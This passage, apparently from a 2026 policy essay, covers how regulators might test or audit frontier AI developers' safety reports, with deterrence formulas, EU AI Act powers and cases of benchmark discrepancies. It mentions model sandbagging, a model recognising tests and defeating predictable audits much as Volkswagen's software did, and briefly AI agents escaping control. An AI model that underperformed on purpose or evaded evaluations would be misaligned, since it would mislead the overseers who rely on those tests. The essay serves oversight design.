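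Malladi allows the regulator to approve a product partly, for instance by limiting sales to some markets or by delaying approval. Let y be the extent of approval, from 0 for a ban to 1 for full release. Applied to the invented example, full release could lead to a regret of $4.7 billion, because a dangerous model would cost $5 billion when holding it would have cost only $300 million. A ban could lead to a regret of $300 million, if the model turned out to be safe. Under partial approval, the possible regrets are y(L − D) if the model is dangerous and (1 − y)D if it is safe. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, which happens at:

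y = D/L

In the example, y is 6%, and the largest possible regret is $282 million.

That is very close to a ban, and hardly better than one. The approach produces this result because it gives the worst case the same weight whether it is likely or almost impossible. The recommendation would be 6% approval both for a model with a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous and for one that was probably dangerous.

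The calculation also assumes that harm grows in proportion to how widely a product is approved. This may be roughly true of a drug, but a terrorist needs only one account to misuse a model, so it matters a great deal which 6% of users get access. Developers already choose these users with some care. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations.

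Malladi's model is more useful as a warning about how regulators behave. It can explain why an agency that fears criticism delays or limits approval even when it expects to learn nothing in the meantime. If the agency is also blamed for the costs it imposes on firms, it may grant partial approval to a firm with no evidence and still refuse full approval to a firm with strong evidence. An AI regulator could settle on restricted release because it looks prudent, without asking whether a test would resolve the question. When the regulator has even a rough range for π, break-even analysis is the better guide.

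### When the European Commission may test a model

EU law comes closest to this selective approach. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models in two situations, according to the official text on the Commission's *Article 92* page. It does not require the Commission to test each model before release.

The AI Office, acting for the Commission, may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has requested from the developer is insufficient. This fits the logic of the value of information. Documents are usually cheaper than tests, so it makes sense to ask for them first and test only if they leave an important question open.

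The AI Office may also investigate "systemic risks at Union level", meaning dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It may do so "in particular" after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts, so an alert is not required. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. At least a simple majority of the panel must agree, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

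In both cases the AI Office must first consult the board that represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.

Neither trigger requires officials to estimate the value or cost of an evaluation, so they can act on a danger they can't quantify. But they could also assign scarce testers to a case that worries the public and neglect a reassuring report with no visible fault. An insufficient answer or an alert from experts suggests that π may be high, but not that a test would be accurate enough to help.

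The Commission seems to have begun with the easier step of requesting information. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and late that month it sent requests to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. In October it was still reviewing their answers about safety and security, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not mean that any of the companies broke the law.

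Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, argued that the Commission should focus on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The formula supports focusing on those developers, because L is probably largest for the most capable models.

### What evaluators may see

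Before August, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Only the AI Security Institute in Britain, which is outside the EU, had tested Mythos directly.

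The European Commission can now demand access to AI models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, allows it to ask for a model's weights, its source code and the systems that host it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model. Their access can include everything available to the developer's own employees, and the developer must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

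Such access should raise s, the chance of detecting a danger. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, gives the example of METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 model, which METR warned were not robust to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model). Evaluators who can examine a model's internal reasoning are more likely to notice sandbagging.

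The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could study the tests and adapt its model to them. Few private evaluators could insist on this.

Before appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, criticised the draft rules as weaker than those of the European Medicines Agency, which considers industry employment over the previous three years. But Uuk wanted to let people move straight from AI developers into evaluation until August 2028, because so few others have the skills.

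The Commission adopted some of Uuk's suggestions. The final rules require experts to declare their interests and let the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. Uuk also asked for rules that tie the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk and require the Commission to publish a summary of its findings, but the final rules do neither. A test loses some of its value if its findings stay secret, because other governments and the public can't use them.

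The AI Office is still working out how to use longer evaluations inside companies. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluators. The Commission asked what access the evaluators should have, when a developer might delay or redact their reports, and who should judge their qualifications. OpenAI kept considerable influence over similar matters in its recent agreements with its assessors.

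### What may follow an evaluation

A test is valuable only if the regulator can act on the result, and the Commission has much stronger powers to do so than California or New York. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

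Developers have good reason to comply, because under *Article 101* the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the developer intentionally or negligently refused access to a model, ignored a requested measure, supplied misleading information or broke the Act's other rules.

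The weakness is that a developer can usually release a model in the EU without waiting for an evaluation, so the Commission may be deciding whether to withdraw a model that people already use. By then, some of the harm may have happened, and recalling a model with published weights may achieve very little. In the formula, holding the model would then avert only part of L.

In an emergency, the Commission can stop a model from reaching the market. The implementing rules allow such interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The measures might therefore not cover a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. They are also available only before the Commission opens formal proceedings, a restriction that Uuk had called arbitrary.

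The Commission might also hesitate for political reasons. Soares reports that after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". If officials would not dare to restrict a leading American model, evaluating it would be much less useful to them than their legal powers suggest.

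### The exemption for similar models

The EU's code of practice adds a selective rule for outside testing by developers. Companies can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods to assess systemic risk, unless they can conclusively rule it out with less advanced ones.

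According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code exempts a developer from outside evaluation if its model has already proved comparably safe, or if the developer can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The developer judges whether a model is comparably safe partly by comparing its benchmark scores with those of an earlier model.

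The exemption for similar models can be good policy. Suppose an earlier model had passed the test in the invented example, run by outsiders. The chance that the earlier model was dangerous would fall from 2% to about 0.6%. If the new model was just as safe, testing it would be worth only about $6 million, far less than the $35 million cost.

But the argument is much weaker if the earlier model was cleared only on its developer's word. In that case, π would still be 2% and an outside test of the new model would still be worth $51 million. Anthropic's case that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 rests largely on its similarity to Mythos 5.1, and the LessWrong reviewers found no sign that a third party had assessed the chemical and biological evidence for that model. If Anthropic used the exemption for Opus 5.5, it would be relying on a judgement about Mythos 5.1 that outsiders had apparently never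 checked.

Small changes can also accumulate. Even if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last and each comparison seems reasonable, the tenth model could be far more dangerous than the one outsiders tested. The Commission could limit this risk by requiring a new outside evaluation after a certain number of releases, or whenever a model's scores have risen by a set amount since the last evaluation.

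The exemption for developers that can't find an evaluator is harder to defend. A shortage of qualified people isn't evidence that a model is safe, and evaluators may be scarcest for novel weapons, where a missed danger could do the most harm. A better rule would require the developer to tell the AI Office that it can't find an evaluator. The Office could then look for one itself or decide whether to delay the model. Both exemptions also let a developer predict which of its models won't be tested by outsiders, and it may take less care over its reports on those models.

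## Unpredictable audits to keep reports honest

A regulator can pick developers' reports at random and test the models they describe. Developers would have a reason to prepare every report carefully, because they could not tell in advance which ones the regulator would check. The regulator would also run far fewer tests than if it tested every model.

Such an audit can be worth running even when the report is probably true. In the invented example of a $35 million test, the result was worth nothing when the chance of a wrong report, π, was only 0.3%. That calculation treats π as fixed, but π may be low partly because the developer expects someone to check, and it could rise if the regulator stopped auditing. Suppose π would be 2% without audits and 0.3% with them. Releasing a dangerous model costs $5 billion on average in the example, so audits would cut the expected loss per release from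 $100 million to $15 million, even if no audit changed a decision.

### The deterrence condition

Let g be what a developer gains by misreporting, such as the profit from releasing a model earlier or without costly safeguards. If the regulator catches the developer, the developer loses g and pays a fine, F. The chance of this is p × s, where p is the chance that the regulator audits the report and s is the chance that an audit detects the danger the developer hid.

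An honest developer neither gains g nor pays F, so its payoff is zero. A developer that misreports can expect, on average:

(1 − ps)g − psF

Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which happens when:

ps ≥ g/(g + F)

As an invented example, suppose g is $200 million and F is $1.5 billion. The right-hand side is then about 12%. The regulator must audit about 17% of reports if the audit detects 70% of hidden dangers, and about 29% if it detects only 40%. The table shows how the required audit probability changes with the fine.

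| Fine | Audit probability needed if s is 0.7 | If s is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |
| $100 million | 95% | No rate is enough |
| $600 million | 36% | 63% |
| $1.5 billion | 17% | 29% |
| $5 billion | 5% | 10% |

California's maximum fine for a single violation, $1 million, is too small to be useful here, because even if the regulator audited every report, the audits would have to detect more than 99% of lies to deter lying. The EU's fines could reach the range in the third row for a company with a turnover of about €20 billion.

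The condition is stricter if the developer can keep its gain, perhaps because an early release won customers who stayed. The fine alone must then outweigh g, and the required audit probabilities in the main example rise to 19% and 33%.

Auditing 17% of reports at $35 million per audit adds an average of about $6 million to the cost of each report. That is a small cost if the audits cut the expected loss by $85 million, but the saving depends on how many wrong reports are lies that a fine could deter.

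### Which claims to verify

Economists have studied this kind of checking since Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In Townsend's model, a borrower knows how much a project has earned, but the lender must pay to find out. The best arrangement resembles an ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender verifies the earnings only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. A borrower who pays in full has nothing to gain by lying, so checking would waste money.

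An AI regulator should therefore save its audits for reassuring reports. A developer that reports its model has crossed a capability threshold takes on extra burdens, so the regulator has little reason to doubt it. Some developers may exaggerate a model's power for publicity, but that is much less dangerous than understating it.

Townsend's lender verifies every claim of poverty. Jaag recounts in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) how later economists worked out when it is better to verify only some claims, chosen at random. Jaag compares random audits with certification and the government's own monitoring, and finds that the best choice depends on what each costs. In Jaag's model, keeping reports truthful takes more auditing when the activity is riskier, so a regulator should discourage the activity more strongly when audits are expensive.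 The model concerns networks of producers, but the reasoning seems to carry over to frontier AI. If testing is very expensive, a regulator has more reason to require strong safeguards whatever the developer reports.

### The temptation to stop auditing

Audits deter lies only if developers believe that the regulator will keep running them. If every report is honest, each audit costs $35 million and finds no lie, so a regulator that considers only the report in front of it would stop auditing. Developers would expect this and start to misreport, which would make audits worthwhile again.

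Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. It has no stable outcome in which the regulator always audits or never does. Instead, the regulator audits just often enough to make the developer indifferent between honesty and lying, at the p given by the deterrence condition. The developer lies just often enough to make the regulator indifferent about auditing. Let q be the chance that a report is a lie, c the cost of an audit and B the benefit of catching a lie. The regulator is indifferent when qsB equals c, so:

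q = c/(sB)

In the example, c is $35 million and s is 0.7. B is $4.7 billion, which is the $5 billion loss the regulator averts minus the $300 million cost of holding the model back. If we ignore false alarms, about 1.1% of reports would be lies.

The fine does not appear in this formula. If lawmakers raised it from $1.5 billion to $5 billion, the regulator would cut its audit rate from 17% to about 5%, and developers would lie as often as before. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this result, known as the paradox of penalties. It cites laboratory experiments in which people did inspect less when punishments were higher, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. Higher fines therefore probably reduce lying somewhat, though by less than they would if the audit rate stayed the same. Cheaper audits reduce lying even in theory, since halving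 the audit cost c halves the lying rate q.

A regulator can escape the paradox by committing itself in advance. If the law required it to audit 18% of reports and developers believed that it would, a rational developer would not lie, because it would expect to gain nothing by lying. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an auditor that commits in this way, with benefit claims as their main example. They find that, under such a commitment, larger penalties and cheaper audits can only help the auditor. They also assume that people who expect to do equally well by lying or telling the truth will do whatever is worst for the auditor. On that assumption, a regulator should audit slightly more often than the deterrence condition requires.

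*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a similar commitment for scientific claims about AI safety. Independent researchers would try to reproduce a preset fraction of the claims, chosen by lottery. A legislature could likewise set a minimum audit rate for frontier models, give the regulator a separate budget for the audits and have someone other than the regulator run the lottery. The legislature would then have to keep funding audits even though most would find no lies, which would be hard to defend when the same testers could be investigating a model that had already caused alarm.

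### Confession at a discount

The threat of an audit can also persuade a developer to correct a false report. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) considers people who have done something harmful and can either confess and accept a guaranteed penalty or stay silent and risk a larger one. They confess if the guaranteed penalty is no more than the expected penalty for silence. When the two are equal, the law deters the harmful act as strongly as it would without self-reporting, but the authorities no longer need to examine the people who confess.

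In the AI example, a developer that lies and does not confess faces a 17% chance of an audit, a 70% chance that the audit detects the lie and a loss of $1.7 billion if it does. Its expected loss is about $200 million, the same as its gain from lying. The regulator could therefore make a developer that confesses give up its gain, but adding a fine would discourage confession. If the regulator audited 30% of reports, the expected loss would be $357 million, so the regulator could also fine a developer that confesses up to $157 million.

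Confession is especially valuable when harm is still spreading. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a toxic spill, where an early report helps limit the damage. An early report would do the same if AI agents had escaped their developer's control. Kaplow and Shavell also argue that the discount for confessing should shrink as the authorities gather evidence, because the offender then expects to be caught anyway.

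Auditors sometimes accuse innocent people. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, if the incentives work perfectly, everyone who is guilty confesses, so everyone the authorities punish for a false report is innocent. Real offenders do not confess so reliably, but the better a system deters lying, the larger the share of its accusations that will be mistaken.

The risk of wrongly accusing honest developers is a reason to avoid relying on rare audits and enormous fines. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models applicants who may fake information, for instance to get a loan. In the model, a would-be cheat cares only about the chance of detection multiplied by the potential loss, so a 10% chance of losing $1 billion deters cheating as much as a 50% chance of losing $200 million. But when audits can wrongly accuse honest applicants, society does better with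 more detection and smaller penalties. Auditing more than is needed to deter cheating also makes society worse off. The model assumes that applicants know the audit rate, as developers would if the law fixed it.

The economist Roland Fryer has suggested letting AI companies choose how to be regulated. According to a summary of his March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article on the blog aritang, a company could open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or keep its secrets and pay for any harm it caused. A company with something to hide would avoid the auditor, which would reveal that it was risky. This might work for ordinary harms, but the riskiest companies might find the second option cheap because they could not pay for all the damage from a catastrophe. According to the summary, companies also don't always know how risky they are.

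### What developers do when they know the plan

A regulator should announce how often it will audit, but not which reports it will check. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure to an auditor 12 times. In one version, the auditor picks four of the reports at random but reveals in advance which ones. The company reports those four honestly and adds five percentage points to the others, so the auditor never sees a discrepancy. This strategy fails when the auditor keeps its choices secret.

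A company can also hide an error by basing its report on fewer cases, because an auditor has to allow for chance variation, which is larger in small samples. If a company reports a rate of 40%, the usual margin is about three points in a sample of 1,000 and nearly ten in a sample of 100, so an error of five points would stand out only in the larger sample. Burnat and Davidson propose flagging any report based on fewer than a minimum number of cases. Expert red teaming of frontier models often falls well short of such a minimum. For example, only three chemical-weapons experts scored Mythos 5.1.

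Developers may respond to what an audit covers as well as when it happens. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with three equally large harms, one of which matters three times as much to society as each of the others. When the auditor concentrates on that harm, the developer puts more than seven times as much effort into reducing it as into reducing either of the others. Total harm, weighted by importance, is about 5% lower than under an audit that treats all three equally, but the two neglected harms are larger. A regulator known to test only for weapons could lead developers to neglect loss of control. It could reduce this risk by sometimes auditing for other dangers without warning.

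Even honest test results can hide a problem if the rules are badly designed. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator that sees only a sample of a service's outputs can keep out every provider that breaks the rules without driving away those that comply. In the proposed scheme, providers pay to enter the market and recover the money through a licence whose value depends on their test results, so a provider that expects poor results stays out. The paper proves that this can work perfectly only if no mixture of non-compliant services would itself comply.

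A company can pass a simple checklist without improving its models. Suppose a service must refuse more than 80% of requests for help with weapons and more than 80% of requests for help with cyberattacks. One model refuses 100% of the weapons requests and 70% of the cyberattack requests, and another does the reverse, so each fails one test. If the company sent every query to one of the two at random, the service would score about 85% on both tests and pass. The regulator could prevent this by testing each model separately, but it would need more access than an ordinary customer has.

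All these results depend on strong assumptions. Both of Burnat and Davidson's papers use synthetic data, so they show which tricks could work but not how often companies would try them. Singh and colleagues' basic model assumes that providers know whether they comply. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits that check whether AI companies remove data from their models, assumes that the auditor already knows important facts about the model. Regulators of frontier AI can't count on either assumption.

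### Random and targeted inspections in Gujarat

Choosing companies by lottery makes audits hard to predict, but many of the audits go to companies that have done nothing wrong. A large trial in Gujarat suggests that this can be a serious drawback. The trial involved the regulator's own inspectors and was separate from the state's experiment with private pollution auditors, which the same economists ran.

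The trial covered 960 highly polluting plants, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The economists randomly assigned 481 of them to receive more inspections and left the other 479 under the usual system. Each plant in the first group was due at least one inspection a year, with a 66% chance of another in each of the following three quarters. The regulator could not choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

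*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that added random inspections of plants. The number of inspections more than doubled, but plants complied only slightly more often. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they had visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters. Using a model fitted to the trial's results, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random.

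The deterrence condition helps explain this. An earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), found that the costs of regulation fell mainly on extreme polluters, so a plant that broke the limit by a moderate amount had little to fear from an inspection. Raising p achieves little when F is close to zero for most offenders.

The result is good evidence against choosing every audit by lottery, but it does not show that an AI regulator could target its audits equally well. Inspectors in Gujarat had experience with hundreds of plants, yet Duflo and colleagues still judged their information about pollution to be poor. An AI regulator would know even less about which reports were false. The trial also measured whether plants obeyed pollution limits, so a regulator that wants honest reports may need a different mix of inspections.

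A sensible compromise is to choose some audits by lottery, so that every report has a chance of being audited, and the rest by judgement. Suppose developers release 20 models a year and the regulator can audit six. A lottery that gave each report a 17% chance would use three or four of those audits, leaving two or three for reports that looked suspicious or covered an unusually capable model.

The regulator could also use each developer's record to decide how often to audit it. Burnat and Davidson simulate an auditor that starts with two audits in 12 rounds and checks every later report once it finds a large discrepancy. This makes the consequences of being caught worse without changing the fine. But a developer that knows when the first two audits will happen can report accurately in those rounds and avoid the extra checks. A developer may also have a clean record only because earlier audits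 were weak.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

Repeated audits are more likely than a single audit to catch a persistent lie, but they can still miss it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor that inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those it inspects. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. This calculation assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the auditor missed it because the test was flawed, repeating the test will not help.

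Volkswagen showed how badly relying on carmakers' own emissions tests can go wrong. American carmakers and importers test their own vehicles and need an EPA certificate before they can sell them. To check some of the results, the agency's laboratory tests a portion of new cars and trucks, along with used vehicles mostly between one and seven years old, according to EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*.

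These checks are partly random and partly a matter of judgement. Under the federal rule reproduced by CounselStack, the EPA can choose a vehicle to test based on the manufacturer's own results. If a confirmatory test changes the fuel economy figure by 3% or more, the manufacturer must test the vehicle again. *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, a guide on TransportPolicy.net, credits the agency's early programmes with deterring fraudulent reports. The EPA could then pay more attention to whether emission controls kept working as cars aged. In 1999, the agency simplified certification and gave manufacturers more control over the timing of production, but required them to test vehicles already in use (EPA, 1999).

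Volkswagen used software to get round all this. From the 2009 model year, the software in its American diesel cars used signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel to recognise the standard laboratory test. It kept emissions within the limit during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The EPA could have put all of these cars through the same laboratory test and found nothing wrong. In the deterrence condition, s was close to zero, so no audit rate or fine would have been enough to deter cheating. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the United States, but such penalties could hardly deter people who expected the cars to pass every test.

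Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. Their results, published in 2014, led California's air regulator and the EPA to investigate. In September 2015, after the agencies threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models, Volkswagen admitted what it had done. The EPA then told carmakers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions, without saying what the tests would involve.

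An AI regulator should therefore vary the content of its audits as well as their timing. A model that recognises tests could defeat a predictable audit much as Volkswagen's cars defeated emissions tests, even if nobody at the developer intended it. The Volkswagen case also shows the value of letting outsiders run their own tests. The university's researchers did not need the company's permission to drive its cars, but developers of restricted-access models can refuse to let outsiders test them.

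### A handful of developers

Most of this theory suits a regulator with many companies to watch. Das and colleagues assume so many agents that no single one can affect the overall pattern of reports, in which case an auditor gains nothing by adjusting its plan to the reports it receives. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so one company's behaviour could change the regulator's plans, and each company can lobby or threaten to stop cooperating.

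An audit lottery can still deter lying when there are few models to audit. If a developer releases four models a year and the audit rate is 17%, it has nearly an even chance of avoiding an audit all year. But it must decide whether to lie before it knows the result of the draw, so the expected penalty is the same as it would be in a large industry.

The bigger problem is that nobody could tell whether the audits were working. Suppose 20 reports arrive each year and 1.1% of them are lies, as in the inspection game. If the regulator audited 17% of reports and each audit of a false report had a 70% chance of detecting the lie, it would catch one about every 40 years. If the audits deterred every lie, it would never catch one. A government looking for savings could easily conclude that the programme was pointless.

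Developers also gain far more from misreporting on some models than on others. If g is $2 billion for a flagship model and the fine is still $1.5 billion, the regulator has to audit about 82% of such reports when s is 0.7. When s is 0.4, even auditing every report is not enough. A lottery therefore suits smaller releases and updates, while the most valuable models need an audit almost every time. This is affordable because there are so few developers. Auditing all 20 models in the example would cost $700 million a year, compared with about $118 million at a rate of 17%. Always auditing five or six flagships would cost much less than auditing all 20.

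Raising the fine to match the developer's gain would be cheaper, but the threat may not be credible, because a government that regards a developer as a national asset may not want to ruin it.

### Honest mistakes

Audits backed by fines, like California's ban on false statements, do little to deter honest errors. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a company that fails to report a toxic chemical because it does not realise the law covers it.

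The value of random audits therefore depends on why reports are wrong. Suppose π is 2% and a quarter of the wrong reports are lies. Auditing 17% of reports might deter all the lies, and would also detect about 12% of the honest mistakes (70% of the 17% audited). About 1.3% of reports would then be wrong and undetected, down from 2%. If three-quarters of the wrong reports were lies, the figure would be about 0.4%.

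Honest mistakes also make lies harder to punish, because a developer that lied can claim it made a reasonable mistake in good faith. The s in the deterrence condition therefore has to include the chance of proving a lie. If the government could prove only half the lies it detected, s would fall from 0.7 to 0.35 and the required audit rate would double to about 34%.

A regulator could help keep reports honest by picking a system card at random and comparing its figures with the original test logs, the experts' score sheets and the list of every test the developer ran. If the developer had withheld a bad result or changed a score, the records might prove it. Such an audit would cost far less than a new evaluation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends similar random spot checks of the materials behind research claims. An audit of records would reveal little about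 a danger the developer had never tested for, so the regulator would still need to test some models itself.

Penalties can also affect how hard a developer looks for danger. If the law punishes developers only for hiding what they know, they may prefer not to find out. If it punishes every error, they have a reason to test thoroughly, but they may also write vaguer reports that nobody can prove wrong. A better approach is to require specific tests and fine developers that skip them or run them carelessly. Auditors can check whether and how a developer ran the tests much more easily than they can judge what it believed.

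## How often developers' reports are wrong

The value of a test or an audit depends on how often developers' reports are wrong, and why. In the invented example, a $35 million test was worth running only if the report error rate, π, was between about 1.5% and 14.7%. Nobody has measured π for frontier models. The closest evidence comes from scattered cases in which outsiders re-tested a developer's claim. These cases provide very little information about how often reports are wrong, though they show a good deal about how errors happen.

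### Different test conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which other models scored less than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, tested it and found that it solved only about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

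The two tests differed in several ways, which may explain the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI may have used better software around the model or let it compute for longer, and that OpenAI's run may have covered 180 problems while Epoch's covered 290. The model had also changed. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that, according to Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general.

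Epoch's Elliot Glazer pointed out that OpenAI's o3 announcement gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, and only the higher one became well known. Epoch's result fits the lower score. OpenAI's headline claim was therefore probably true for a system that its customers couldn't use.

The gap was similar for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch got 11%. In a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch said it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods. An outsider who doesn't fully know a developer's methods can find a discrepancy without being able to tell whether anyone made a mistake.

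Even when a regulator tests a preview itself and gets an accurate result, that result may not apply to the model the developer releases. ARC Prize, a non-profit that makes reasoning tests, measured a preview of o3, which OpenAI never sold, at 76% on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and at 88% with far more computing power. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the two were different models.

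In September 2026, ARC Prize showed that the same model can score very differently depending on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. It tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which lets every model carry forward only the notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between steps, and 96.7% on that harness with its reasoning effort set to "none".

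Both figures are correct, but many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored using the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did this. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Weak elicitation

The lower of Astra's two scores should worry a regulator more. A developer that tested for a dangerous ability with an unsuitable software harness could honestly report that its model had failed, and someone with a better harness could later get the same model to succeed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. If a weapons test had the same weakness, a developer could report accurate scores and still wrongly conclude that its model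 lacked the ability.

Outside reviewers suspected a similar problem in the RNA task that Anthropic used for its CB-2 verdict. The model had less time on that task than the human participants. Nobody has published a rerun with higher limits, so the suspicion remains untested.

### Selective reporting

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models whose weights anyone could download. Meta had entered a version of one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. That version came second, but the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to Skila AI. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental" but, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, did not mention that the results came from a different model than the downloadable one.

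Of these cases, Llama 4 comes closest to an admission of deception. Meta denied training the model on the benchmarks. But Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the same website before the release. A few companies could test many versions this way and publish only the best score, which inflates the result even if every version is equally good. If luck alone gave the versions' scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that ran a weapons test in several ways and published only the least alarming result would understate the model's abilities for the same reason.

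Developers can also be selective about which tests they publish. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was roughly level with two-month-old American models, but CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so at least that figure was sound. The disagreement came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have published its most flattering results, or the model may have learned from public test questions during training, but the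 scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, which protects well against bias. But its chart of the disagreement includes only tests on which DeepSeek's model lagged, even though the model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in the outcome. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" (NIST).

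In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and partly agreed with the company's claims. Z.ai had called it the strongest open model on standard coding tests, which CAISI thought was probably right. Z.ai had also placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private programming test GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's other scores. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so a tester who did not know about it might have accused Z.ai of exaggerating.

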